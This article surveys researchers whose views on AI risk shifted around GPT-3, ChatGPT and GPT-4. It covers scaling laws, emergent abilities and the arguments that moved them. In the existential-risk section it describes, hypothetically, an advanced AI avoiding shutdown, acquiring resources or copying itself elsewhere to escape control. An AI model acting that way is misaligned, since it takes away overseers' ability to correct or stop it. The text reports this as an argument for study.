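# Researchers who turned to AI safety after GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4

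## GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the debate about AI risk before them

Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, followed the debate about the dangers of advanced AI long before it shaped his research. He told the University of Toronto Magazine in 2024 that he had more or less accepted that very powerful AI systems would probably end badly for people, but "thought that was far away". In 2019 he would have said that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could do amazing things but could not reason. After language models appeared that could work through a problem step by step, he concluded that there was less time than he had thought. He turned his research towards AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control. According to the University of Toronto's *What Now?* series, he joined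 the alignment team at the AI company Anthropic during a sabbatical.

Grosse credits recent language models in general, while others name a particular one. Between 2020 and 2023, several researchers and engineers said that GPT-3, ChatGPT or GPT-4, all made by OpenAI, had changed their minds about AI risk, and some changed jobs as a result. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. The following sections check the best-documented accounts against earlier records, where these exist, and compare them with the accounts of people who were worried before GPT-3 and the views of researchers who saw the same models and were not alarmed. They also cover what the models were evidence for and whether it was reasonable to wait for them. "Conversion" here means a reported change of belief about AI risk, of work, or of both, whether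 or not the change was rational.

### How a language model learns, and what scaling laws predict

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters. Developers first chop the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that might follow. Training software then looks up the token that really did follow and computes an error, the loss. Averaged over a text of T tokens, the loss is

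L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token xₜ. If the network gave the right token a probability of 25%, the loss on that token is about 1.39; at 50% it is about 0.69. The software nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, moves on to more text, and does this over and over. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or arithmetic. If the network picks up something like them, that is because they help to predict text.

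How much better does the prediction get when the network grows? In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported an unusually tidy answer. They trained networks ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that with enough training data the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

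Here N_c is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, which is a reduction of about 5%. Similar laws held for the amount of data and for computing power. The network's shape, such as its depth or width, mattered very little.

Five percent per doubling is a small reduction, but it compounds. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the formula implies that an increase of that size cuts the loss by around 30% if data is not a bottleneck. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of a growing computing budget should go to bigger networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

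The scaling laws are curves fitted to experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating them as universal theorems, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the top of their range but noted that the curve must flatten eventually. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so no one can tell from a forecast that average error will fall by 30% which skills will appear as it falls. Someone who accepted the scaling laws in January 2020 could therefore still have been surprised by what GPT-3 could do that May.

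### Three models, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type and was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with the rest from books and Wikipedia. Its design was nearly the same as GPT-2's, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a new way for the model to take on tasks. Until then, engineers had usually prepared a language model for a particular task by training it further on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a user could type worked examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and add a new case at the end. The model would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters.

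The arithmetic results show why some readers found this striking. Given examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right and 80% of three-digit ones. The next largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit additions right. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. The model also made errors such as forgetting to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. This is weaker evidence than the search, because a system that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake. In another test, people who tried to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from human ones were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

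GPT-3 also did many things badly. It got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right, could not spell words backwards, and scored at chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. An observer in 2020 could therefore reasonably have been impressed or unimpressed. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on the model found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more data. GPT-3 also made a strong impression on the researcher Deep Ganguli, among others. But the pseudonymous writer Gwern complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that researchers showed remarkably little interest in the release. Gwern had expected the gains from size to be tailing off by about 100 billion parameters, and was surprised that they were not. The same essay observes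 that standard benchmark scores gave little idea of what it was like to use the model. People who read the GPT-3 paper were therefore, in effect, looking at different evidence from people who tried the model themselves.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched at the end of November 2022, put far more people in the second group. A raw next-word predictor is an awkward thing to talk to. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because text on the web often does. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had described a remedy earlier that year:

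1. Contractors write examples of good answers, and the model trains on them.
2. The contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings.
3. The language model trains by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger.

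OpenAI (2022) applied the same method to conversations. In one demonstration, ChatGPT helped a user debug code by asking for more context and then proposing a fix. In another, the user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. The earlier instruction-following model accepted the premise and said Columbus had enjoyed his visit, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. The World Economic Forum (2022) reported that a million people had tried it by December, and Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* put the number at 100 million within two months. The underlying model had finished training in early 2022, so anyone who changed their mind that December was reacting at least partly to a new way of using existing technology.

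GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was clearly stronger than the previous model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did not disclose the model's size. GPT-4 accepted images as well as text, and could explain the joke in a picture of a bulky old monitor plug stuck into a smartphone. Its most famous result was a score around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated American bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%.

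That percentile was too high because the comparison group had taken the exam in February, when many candidates are retaking it after failing in July. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test-takers and the 62nd of those taking the exam for the first time. GPT-4 still improved on GPT-3.5's score on the same exam, from 213 points out of 400 to 298. Its results on other tests were mixed. It solved 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles from the practice site Leetcode and ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming.

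GPT-4 was also a demanding test of the scaling laws. Shortly after the main training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss from much smaller runs, some with a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast the model's success rate on many short programming problems. OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on one reasoning task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

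By late 2026, language models work as agents that carry out long software and research tasks with little help, and the abilities of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 look basic.

### The argument for existential risk

Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. The simplest argument that AI poses such a risk is that AI may come to surpass us, we may not know how to make it do what we want, and it could then escape our control.

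In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) presented a version of the argument about AI risk to the US Senate. To show how fast abilities were growing, he noted that the most advanced model in 2019 could not reliably count to ten, and that four years later larger systems of a similar kind were writing software. His claim about control starts from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Developers reward behaviour they like and penalise behaviour they dislike, but they cannot yet check which goals the system has learned as a result. Engineers already knew a mild form of misalignment. Ouyang and colleagues called GPT-3 misaligned because it had learned to predict web text, while its users wanted it to follow instructions.

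The usual argument that a mismatch could lead to a loss of control, rather than just an annoying product, is that many different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Sheila McIlraith, a colleague of Grosse's, illustrated this in the University of Toronto Magazine with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to reach the front of the queue as fast as it can, and may hurt people on the way unless someone has told it not to. A far more capable system would have a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, whatever its ultimate goal and even if it hated no one. Bengio said that people might fail to unplug such a system because it might copy itself elsewhere first, or be so useful that its owners would not want to turn it off. He acknowledged a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that nobody has reproduced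 in a laboratory.

The argument was circulating well before GPT-3. Russell was speaking about it in 2013, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on it, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Most machine learning researchers set it aside, partly because of the kind of evidence it offered. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of years spent arguing about AI risk, recalls that critics often dismissed the case as "philosophy". They were right about its form, if not its merits. Grosse told a panel at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre in Toronto, that for a decade much of the case for long-term existential risk had come from careful philosophical reasoning. The systems in question did not exist, so the case relied on thought experiments, and researchers who were used to settling disputes by experiment could not test it.

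Another reason was that human-level AI seemed remote. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls thinking it was so far off that it would probably look quite unlike current methods and bring plenty of benefits first. Few people expected that enlarging existing networks would close the gap. Even members of the team behind the scaling laws, several of whom went on to found Anthropic, thought in 2019 that logical reasoning might be a "wall", according to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*. Gwern accused researchers of caring mainly about staying respectable, a charge that is hard to test because it concerns motives. Researchers didn't need that motive to believe powerful AI was far off, since this was an ordinary reading of the evidence when GPT-2 was the state of the art.

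### Timeline, judgment of danger, and work

A conversion to AI safety can change when a researcher expects AI to match or exceed human abilities (their timeline), how likely they think a catastrophe is once such AI exists, and what they work on. People who describe their own conversion often don't distinguish between these changes.

A little arithmetic shows why the timeline and the judgment of danger need to stay apart. Roughly, a person's credence (the probability they give to a claim) that AI will cause a catastrophe by some date is

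P(catastrophe by that date) = P(human-level AI by then) × P(catastrophe by then, given such AI)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of human-level AI within twenty years, and a 20% chance of catastrophe in that period if it arrives, which makes the overall risk 2%. If they see a new model and raise the first estimate to 60%, the overall risk rises to 12%. They may well feel that they have changed their mind about the danger, even though they think such AI would be just as dangerous as before. In practice, a shorter timeline could also raise the second estimate, because it leaves less time to work out safeguards.

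Grosse's account fits this pattern closely. He already thought that very powerful AI would probably end badly, the models shortened his timeline, and he then turned to safety work. Hinton's best-known remark is harder to classify. He said in 2023 that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). That remark is about what machines will be able to do, and more evidence is needed to tell whether he also changed his judgment of the danger.

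Work is the easiest of the three to check, because jobs and publications leave dated records, but it is a poor measure of belief. A person may be very frightened and see nothing useful to do about it, or may move into safety research because the problems have become interesting and the work is now funded.

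## David Krueger and Joe Carlsmith: worried before GPT-3

David Krueger and Joe Carlsmith both worried about AI years before GPT-3, so their accounts are a useful baseline for later ones. Both accounts resemble argument-driven conversions, in which a person changes their mind mainly by reading or hearing reasons, before any system has shown the abilities in question. But Krueger's also includes, midway through, a capability shock, which is an encounter with an AI system that does something the observer had thought far off. Carlsmith felt little fear of what he already believed until he had tried newer models.

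### Krueger and an online course in 2012

When Krueger started at Reed College in 2007, he thought of AI as science fiction. A fellow student who admired the futurist Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that creating it would be the most important event in human history, but nothing he studied suggested that this would happen soon. Machine learning seemed to him like statistics with a grander name. On a summer neuroscience programme in 2009, he heard a professor give a five-minute talk on deep learning. He liked the idea at once, but the professor ended the talk by saying that it didn't work.

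His fears in those years were mostly about society. Economists like Keynes had expected a fifteen-hour working week by now, but people were still working long hours and competing for status. Krueger suspected that the same competition could drive people to gradually replace themselves with machines. He had also read online the argument that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) might escape control and kill everyone. He told Henri Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he found this argument compelling but that its proponents put too much weight on technical error. In his view, people might well build a ruthless system on purpose because it would make more money. Krueger (2023) wrote in *Facing AI extinction* that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of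 escaping and killing everyone.

In late 2012 Krueger was close to giving up on a career in music and could not choose between seven subjects for graduate school. He started an online course on neural networks taught by Geoffrey Hinton, whose group in Toronto had just won the leading image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a network far ahead of anything before it. A network that wrote text one character at a time impressed Krueger even more. Its text rambled and made little sense, but it contained plausible invented words. Krueger had thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Now it seemed more like a couple of decades, and in a single afternoon he decided that he had to join a deep learning group.

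That was a capability shock, and the program behind much of it was a distant forerunner of GPT-3, which also writes by adding one small piece of text after another. It changed his timeline. He told Mattila that before 2012 he already worried about AI but thought more about how to organise society better, because he had time. Roger Grosse went through much the same sequence years later, but he needed to see models that could work through a problem step by step, whereas a page of near-nonsense with some good made-up words in it was enough for Krueger.

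Krueger has told this story several times, and the versions mostly agree. In 2023 he wrote that he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. By 2026 he remembered his estimate as "centuries away", longer than the century he gives elsewhere, but either would have left him free to do something else. In *David Krueger*, a Future of Life Institute profile from his time at the University of Cambridge, he gave existential risk as a main reason for entering the field. These are all recollections. The closest thing to a record from the time is an email he sent to his laboratory's mailing list after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. In it, he debated Yoshua Bengio, a member of the same laboratory, and sided mostly with the "alarmists". The email supports his claim that he was worried long before GPT-3, but he gives the drop from a century to two decades from memory.

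### What Krueger found in Montreal

Krueger joined Bengio's laboratory at the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013 to learn deep learning and to find out whether the experts knew something he didn't. The warnings about extinction came from outside the field, so it was reasonable to suppose that people inside it had an answer. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had hoped they would have good reasons not to worry. Otherwise, he thought, they either looked forward to AI replacing humanity or had not really thought about it. With a few alarming exceptions, they had not thought about it. Once, over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger said it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

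The experts had not studied the argument, so their calm told a master's student very little. If they had studied it and rejected it, he would have had a strong reason to defer to them. Losing this reason for comfort did not give him a new reason for fear, but it would have had a similar effect on his overall estimate. He is not a neutral judge of the replies he got, and he thinks nearly all the counterarguments he has heard since were poor.

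In *Facing AI extinction*, he traces the silence to several waves of hype that had come to nothing. By 2012, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and worked on narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question, researchers were quick to call them ignorant.

Bostrom's book made the question harder to avoid, but Krueger recalls that it annoyed nearly all of his colleagues. He thinks they discussed it only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. His memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, describes how the people around him treated even Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, as a man from an earlier era whose opinion no longer counted. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

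By 2016 a leading machine learning conference had held a workshop on AI safety, and the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and then describe some work on computer vision. The memoir mostly describes this kind of indifference, which fits awkwardly with his parliamentary testimony. There he said that extinction risk had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it. Both accounts could be true of different people or settings.

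The language models of the 2020s seem to have changed Krueger's actions more than his beliefs. In 2023, after ChatGPT, he initiated a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. He then helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute. He left in early 2024, partly because the job stopped him from speaking publicly and partly because he thought the institute's safety tests gave false assurance. He now runs a campaigning organisation called Evitable, and in September 2026 he called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development, as Vennavally-Rao reported in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (2026).

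His forecast has hardly moved. His first estimate, a couple of decades from 2012, comes out at roughly 2032. In 2026 he told Mattila that superhuman AI would probably arrive within four years, or by about 2030. If he remembers the first estimate correctly, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought his date forward by about two years, which is well within the vagueness of "a couple of decades".

### Carlsmith: persuaded, but not yet afraid

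Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, first heard about AI risk in 2013, at something like a picnic, while talking to a man from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith recalls that he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*, but the other man did not laugh. Carlsmith later talked to more people and read *Superintelligence*. He still had questions, but the argument seemed strong enough to take seriously and the stakes very large.

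Carlsmith could not picture an AI catastrophe. He pictured charred cities and poisoned ash when he thought about nuclear war, and hazmat suits and body bags when he thought about engineered diseases. For AI he had nanobots, which he wasn't good at imagining. He remembers looking at farmland from a bus and wondering whether he was supposed to believe that computers would one day cover it. Late one night at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked in 2017 and 2018, he asked a man passing through the kitchen how to imagine an AI killing us, and the man said "whirling knives".

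In Carlsmith's terms, the argument had convinced his head, and those of many people he met in the field, while their guts still expected ordinary life. At the time, he thought that a gut can be smarter than a head, and that his own might be picking up a flaw in the argument that he couldn't yet put into words.

He went to work on the subject anyway, joining the foundation Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019, on a team that investigated the beliefs about AI behind the foundation's choice of causes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) remembers hoping, before he took the job, that he would someday get the chance to sit down and figure out what he thought about "all this AI stuff". So he began working on AI risk professionally while he was still forming his view of it, and years before it frightened him.

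One result of the work was a number. In a report on the risk from AI, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives the risk if such systems do arrive:

0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 0.08

Soon after releasing the report, Carlsmith decided that 8% was too low. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more than 8% scared. By his account, he changed his mind through reflection, without a new model to prompt him. Krueger had revised his timeline for advanced AI one afternoon in 2012, while Carlsmith revised his view of how dangerous it would be once it existed.

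The new generation of language models should not have surprised him much. He knew about scaling laws, did not think that language models had learned only shallow patterns, and expected them to improve fast. But when he first played with one of the new models, his gut reaction was "real deal" and "fire alarm". He had reacted similarly when he spoke aloud to an AI and it answered in a very human-sounding voice. He realised that some part of him had never imagined that people would simply be able to talk to an intelligent machine, even though he had used Apple's voice assistant Siri.

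In April 2023 he opened a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and threw a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation too. A friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming, and he had not doubted it. Around the same time he had a nightmare about the launch of a new AI system. The system wrote each person in the audience a message that required impossible knowledge of them, and as he read his own he thought, "it's just like they said". After waking, he found this odd, because "they" were the people who worried about AI and he was one of them.

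Carlsmith suspects that most of this was a mistake. If he had really expected the progress, seeing it should not have moved him so far, and he argues from probability theory that people should worry in advance. He partly allows a more charitable reading, that he had expected fast progress without being certain of it, so seeing it happen was some evidence. His 65% forecast doesn't show how much he had foreseen, because someone can be quite confident of advanced AI by 2070 and still unsure whether anything like ChatGPT will exist by 2022.

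Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in 2025. He now works at Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude, a document that sets out the character the company wants the model to have, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. When he announced the move, he wrote that he thought the company's effect on the world was positive on balance, but that he was less sure than he would like. He also thought he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there. Krueger, who met much the same arguments at about the same time, wants governments to stop development of the systems Anthropic builds. Carlsmith also favours some form of restraint, but he does not want to rely on it alone and thinks people should also be learning how to make frontier systems safe.

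### Jaan Tallinn, Julia Wise and the influence of Yudkowsky

Much of the writing on AI risk before Bostrom's book came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and written the *Sequences*, a long series of essays on reasoning and AI, for the web forum LessWrong. In the accounts here, his writing and Bostrom's mostly reached people who did not work in AI. Krueger had not yet entered the field when he encountered the arguments, Carlsmith was a philosopher, and Jaan Tallinn was a programmer who had helped create Skype.

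Tallinn's case is the closest to a pure conversion by argument, and the best dated. In a May 2011 conversation with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he said the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He considered this by far its most important contribution and admitted that he knew little of its research. He had also talked to AI developers and found that they were not necessarily aware of the issue, much as Krueger would find in Montreal two years later. In August 2011, a year before AlexNet, he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that he was concerned that AIs superior to humans would wipe us out, and that he wished more people would think about the risk. One of the listeners wrote up the talk the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011).

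Tallinn may still have been easier to persuade than most people. In a conversation with Edge, he described his career as surfing Moore's Law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Better graphics cards had made programming skill matter less in computer games, so he and his colleagues left that business for the internet. Having to change trades may have made it natural for him to ask where exponential growth in computing would lead, though this is a guess and not his own explanation.

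Tallinn went on to recruit others. In a shared taxi in Copenhagen, he told a Cambridge philosopher that he thought he was as likely to die from an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. The philosopher later described the ride in CSER's *Cambridge cabs and Copenhagen*, an account of his route into the study of existential risk. Tallinn also put his own money into the field, according to the introduction to Tallinn and Labenz's *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*.

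Julia Wise read a lot of LessWrong in 2011 and came away not wanting money to be spent on the problem of misaligned AI. She was active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization*, Wise (2022) remembers accepting that misaligned AI might end everything, but thinking that this might not be so bad, given how much suffering there was. She also remembers not knowing what anyone could do about it.

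Looking back, she suspects she had other underlying reasons. She had committed herself to global health and did not want a rival cause. The only practical step seemed to be donating to Yudkowsky's institute, and she did not understand what it was doing. The people who cared about AI all seemed to be "California tech guys", which wasn't her culture.

Wise changed her mind in 2017 because of a friend who had once worked at Yudkowsky's institute. The friend had talked to some old colleagues and become particularly worried that advanced AI might come soon. The friend was also a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit, and Wise felt that she was one of her own people. Wise began to take the risk seriously and to feel it viscerally. More private feelings had also shifted over the years. Her sense that the world contained more suffering than it was worth rose and fell with her depression, and having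 children made her feel strongly that they must have long and healthy lives.

Wise draws the lesson that a person's subculture is little evidence of whether they are right. A reader, Spencer Becker-Kahn, pointed out in 2024 that her story seems to teach the opposite, since an emotional appeal from a friend had moved her when the available arguments had not. Wise fully agreed, adding that people do choose which arguments to dig into for arbitrary and tribal reasons. The objection is slightly too strong. The friend had just revised her views based on what her contacts in the field told her, so her alarm was a kind of testimony, which it is often sensible to give weight to when it comes from someone you trust. But similar testimony had been available on LessWrong for six years from people Wise did not identify with, and she had discounted it.

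The change had little effect on her work. She became more willing to donate to AI safety but found few obvious projects that still needed money, so she kept giving to global health and to building the effective altruism community. She also encouraged others to consider working on global catastrophic risks.

Erin Braid, who replied to Wise's essay, found the logic of the *Sequences* convincing almost at once, around 2012, but then spent years uncomfortable and even angry about how central AI safety was becoming. Braid wanted the movement to save more children from malaria and feared that talk of AI would put people off. It also bothered Braid that the essays were so insistent but offered so little to do. The ways to show that you had understood them seemed to be moving to Berkeley, blogging about ethics or spending $100,000 to have your body frozen. Braid's discomfort faded partly because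 AI safety later became more concrete. Wise also found the field more concrete in 2017 than in 2011, particularly AI policy. It mattered to both that there was now recognisable work to do, which was the case well before GPT-3.

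## Deep Ganguli, Scott Aaronson and the response to GPT-3

When OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, Deep Ganguli's job was already to think about what AI might do to society. He describes himself on his website as the founding research director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, with a doctorate in computational neuroscience. Field (2025) recounts his reaction to the paper in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile of his current team for The Verge. Ganguli learned of the paper one night during lockdown, and it worried him. The model was doing things he had never thought possible for AI, and the scaling results gave no sign that progress was slowing. When he imagined the trend continuing for another five years, the changes to society seemed immeasurable, and he felt he had to get involved.

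This was a capability shock, but the scaling results alone don't explain it. Field calls GPT-3 potentially ten times more advanced than any other model of its kind, but the tenfold difference was in the number of parameters. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by only about 16%. Ganguli's forecast of immeasurable changes in society therefore assumed that further small reductions in loss would keep bringing large new abilities. That was a reasonable assumption after GPT-3, but the scaling curves did not imply it. Hindsight may also have affected the account in the profile, which appeared in December 2025, after his five years had run out in May and the outcome was known.

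In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. Deep Ganguli and three others wrote up the meeting a few months later in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, which noted a sense of urgency. One participant said that the growth of abilities with model size felt like a law of physics. Another called GPT-3 "completely alien" and said it was the first system for which it wasn't dumb to ask whether it was AGI, a machine able to learn and understand anything a human can. Some thought OpenAI might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results.

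The meeting's rules kept the speakers anonymous, so nobody can tell which of these views were Ganguli's. The harms they discussed were mostly disinformation, bias and the effects of automation on jobs, and the write-up does not mention extinction. They also discussed alignment, but largely as a matter of getting models to give more weight to the mistakes that matter most. One participant observed that some language models treat all words alike, whereas people care far more about a wrong age than a misplaced preposition.

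Ganguli stayed at Stanford for at least ten months after he read the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic did not exist until the beginning of 2021, when seven people from OpenAI founded it, according to an interview on the FLI Podcast. His friend Jack Clark, previously OpenAI's policy director, was a co-founder, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025). The two had already worked together. Clark helped write up the October meeting, and in March 2021 *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) listed him as co-director of its steering committee and Ganguli as a member, still at Stanford. By February 2022 Ganguli was publishing from Anthropic. In Field's profile he speaks of his four years there, so he probably moved in the second half of 2021.

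Clark wanted to hire him to ensure that AI "interacts positively with people", in Field's account. GPT-3 gave Ganguli a reason to get involved, and Clark offered him a job that resembled his old one. He began as a one-man team studying the effects of AI on society. By late 2025 the team had nine members, in a company of more than 2,000, and had worked on elections, discrimination, persuasion and the economy. It had also built Clio, a tool that groups people's conversations with Claude by topic. All of this counts as AI safety in the broad sense, but none of it shows that GPT-3 persuaded Ganguli that AI might escape human control. His expectations changed before he moved to a new employer, but his subject stayed much the same.

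Some of his colleagues seem to have changed their minds after they arrived. Jared Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws and became Anthropic's chief scientist, said in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that many people joined the company thinking that AI was a big deal. They were very sceptical of the long-term concerns, he said, until they found the systems much more capable than they had expected. Kaplan attributes the change to the technology, but working among colleagues who were already worried may also have influenced them.

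### Predictable error, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, described more exactly what was strange about GPT-3. Developers can forecast a larger model's average loss quite accurately, but not which specific abilities it will have, just as a season's average weather is easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

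Their clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Accuracy rose tenfold between the last two, while the formula of Kaplan and colleagues implies that loss fell by only about 18%. Anyone who had tested only the smaller models would have had little reason to expect the full model to add such numbers well.

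The other examples are less clear-cut. The share of programs by Google's models that solved a given programming problem rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. DeepMind's language model Gopher answered 60% of the questions on a broad multiple-choice test correctly at 280 billion parameters, while all the versions below 6 billion scored under 30%, where guessing would give 25%. But those model sizes differ almost fiftyfold, so the scores don't show how sudden the improvement was.

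A model may also have an ability that nobody knows about because nobody has typed in the right request. To demonstrate this, Ganguli and colleagues chose a task that they thought no language model should ever do, predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They gave models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, though nobody had set out to build a language model that could do this. COMPAS, a program designed to score this risk, was right 66% of the time. When the descriptions included race, the model was also biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly predicted that they would 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

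Ganguli and colleagues thought that companies would be pushed to build large models before anyone understood them, because predictable loss makes an expensive training run a safer investment even when the model's abilities, and the harm it could do, are hard to predict. They also noted that universities were falling behind. The largest freely available language models at the time had at most about 20 billion parameters, and academics could usually use bigger ones only through a service that a company controlled. They proposed shared computing infrastructure for outside researchers. Ganguli himself had joined a company, and he told Field that one attraction was data he could not have studied otherwise.

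*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* described tasks on which models perform close to chance until they reach some critical size, then rise well above chance. Three researchers at Stanford later called this sudden rise a "mirage", according to Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills*. They accept that larger models do better, but argue that the improvement can look smooth or sudden depending on how researchers score the answers, and sometimes on how few questions they ask.

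Three-digit addition shows how this could happen. The usual scoring gives a model no credit for getting two digits out of three right. Suppose that a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. Then

P(whole answer right) = p × p × p = p³

and the cube root of the reported score gives the implied accuracy per digit:

| Parameters | Loss relative to a 6-billion model | Whole answers right | Implied accuracy per digit |
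|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 6 billion | 1.00 | under 1% | under 22% |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 0.77 | 80% | 93% |

When each digit is scored separately, accuracy roughly doubles at each step, which looks much less like a sudden jump. The figures are only illustrative, because some sums have four digits and a forgotten carry can make more than one digit wrong. The number of questions also matters, because a model that can do one sum in a thousand has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of a hundred, and would seem unable to add at all.

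This is a good objection to the claim that nobody could have seen such abilities coming. A forecaster who gave credit for partly correct answers might have foreseen that models would learn to add, and OpenAI did later predict GPT-4's success rate on many short programming problems. The objection does less to remove the safety concern, because someone who relies on a model for a sum needs the whole answer, and wholly correct answers still went from rare to usual between 13 and 175 billion parameters. A forecaster must also know which ability to measure, and few people would have thought of testing a text predictor on criminal records. In a 2023 Quanta article, reposted that year as *transformers robots in disguise*, Ganguli said that researchers did not know how to tell in which applications a capacity for harm would arise, whether smoothly or unpredictably.

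### Aaronson's invitation to OpenAI

Scott Aaronson took longer to act on GPT-3. He is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works on quantum computing and computational complexity, the study of how much work it takes to solve different kinds of problems. In June 2022, he announced in a blog post, *OpenAI!*, that he would spend a year on leave at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety.

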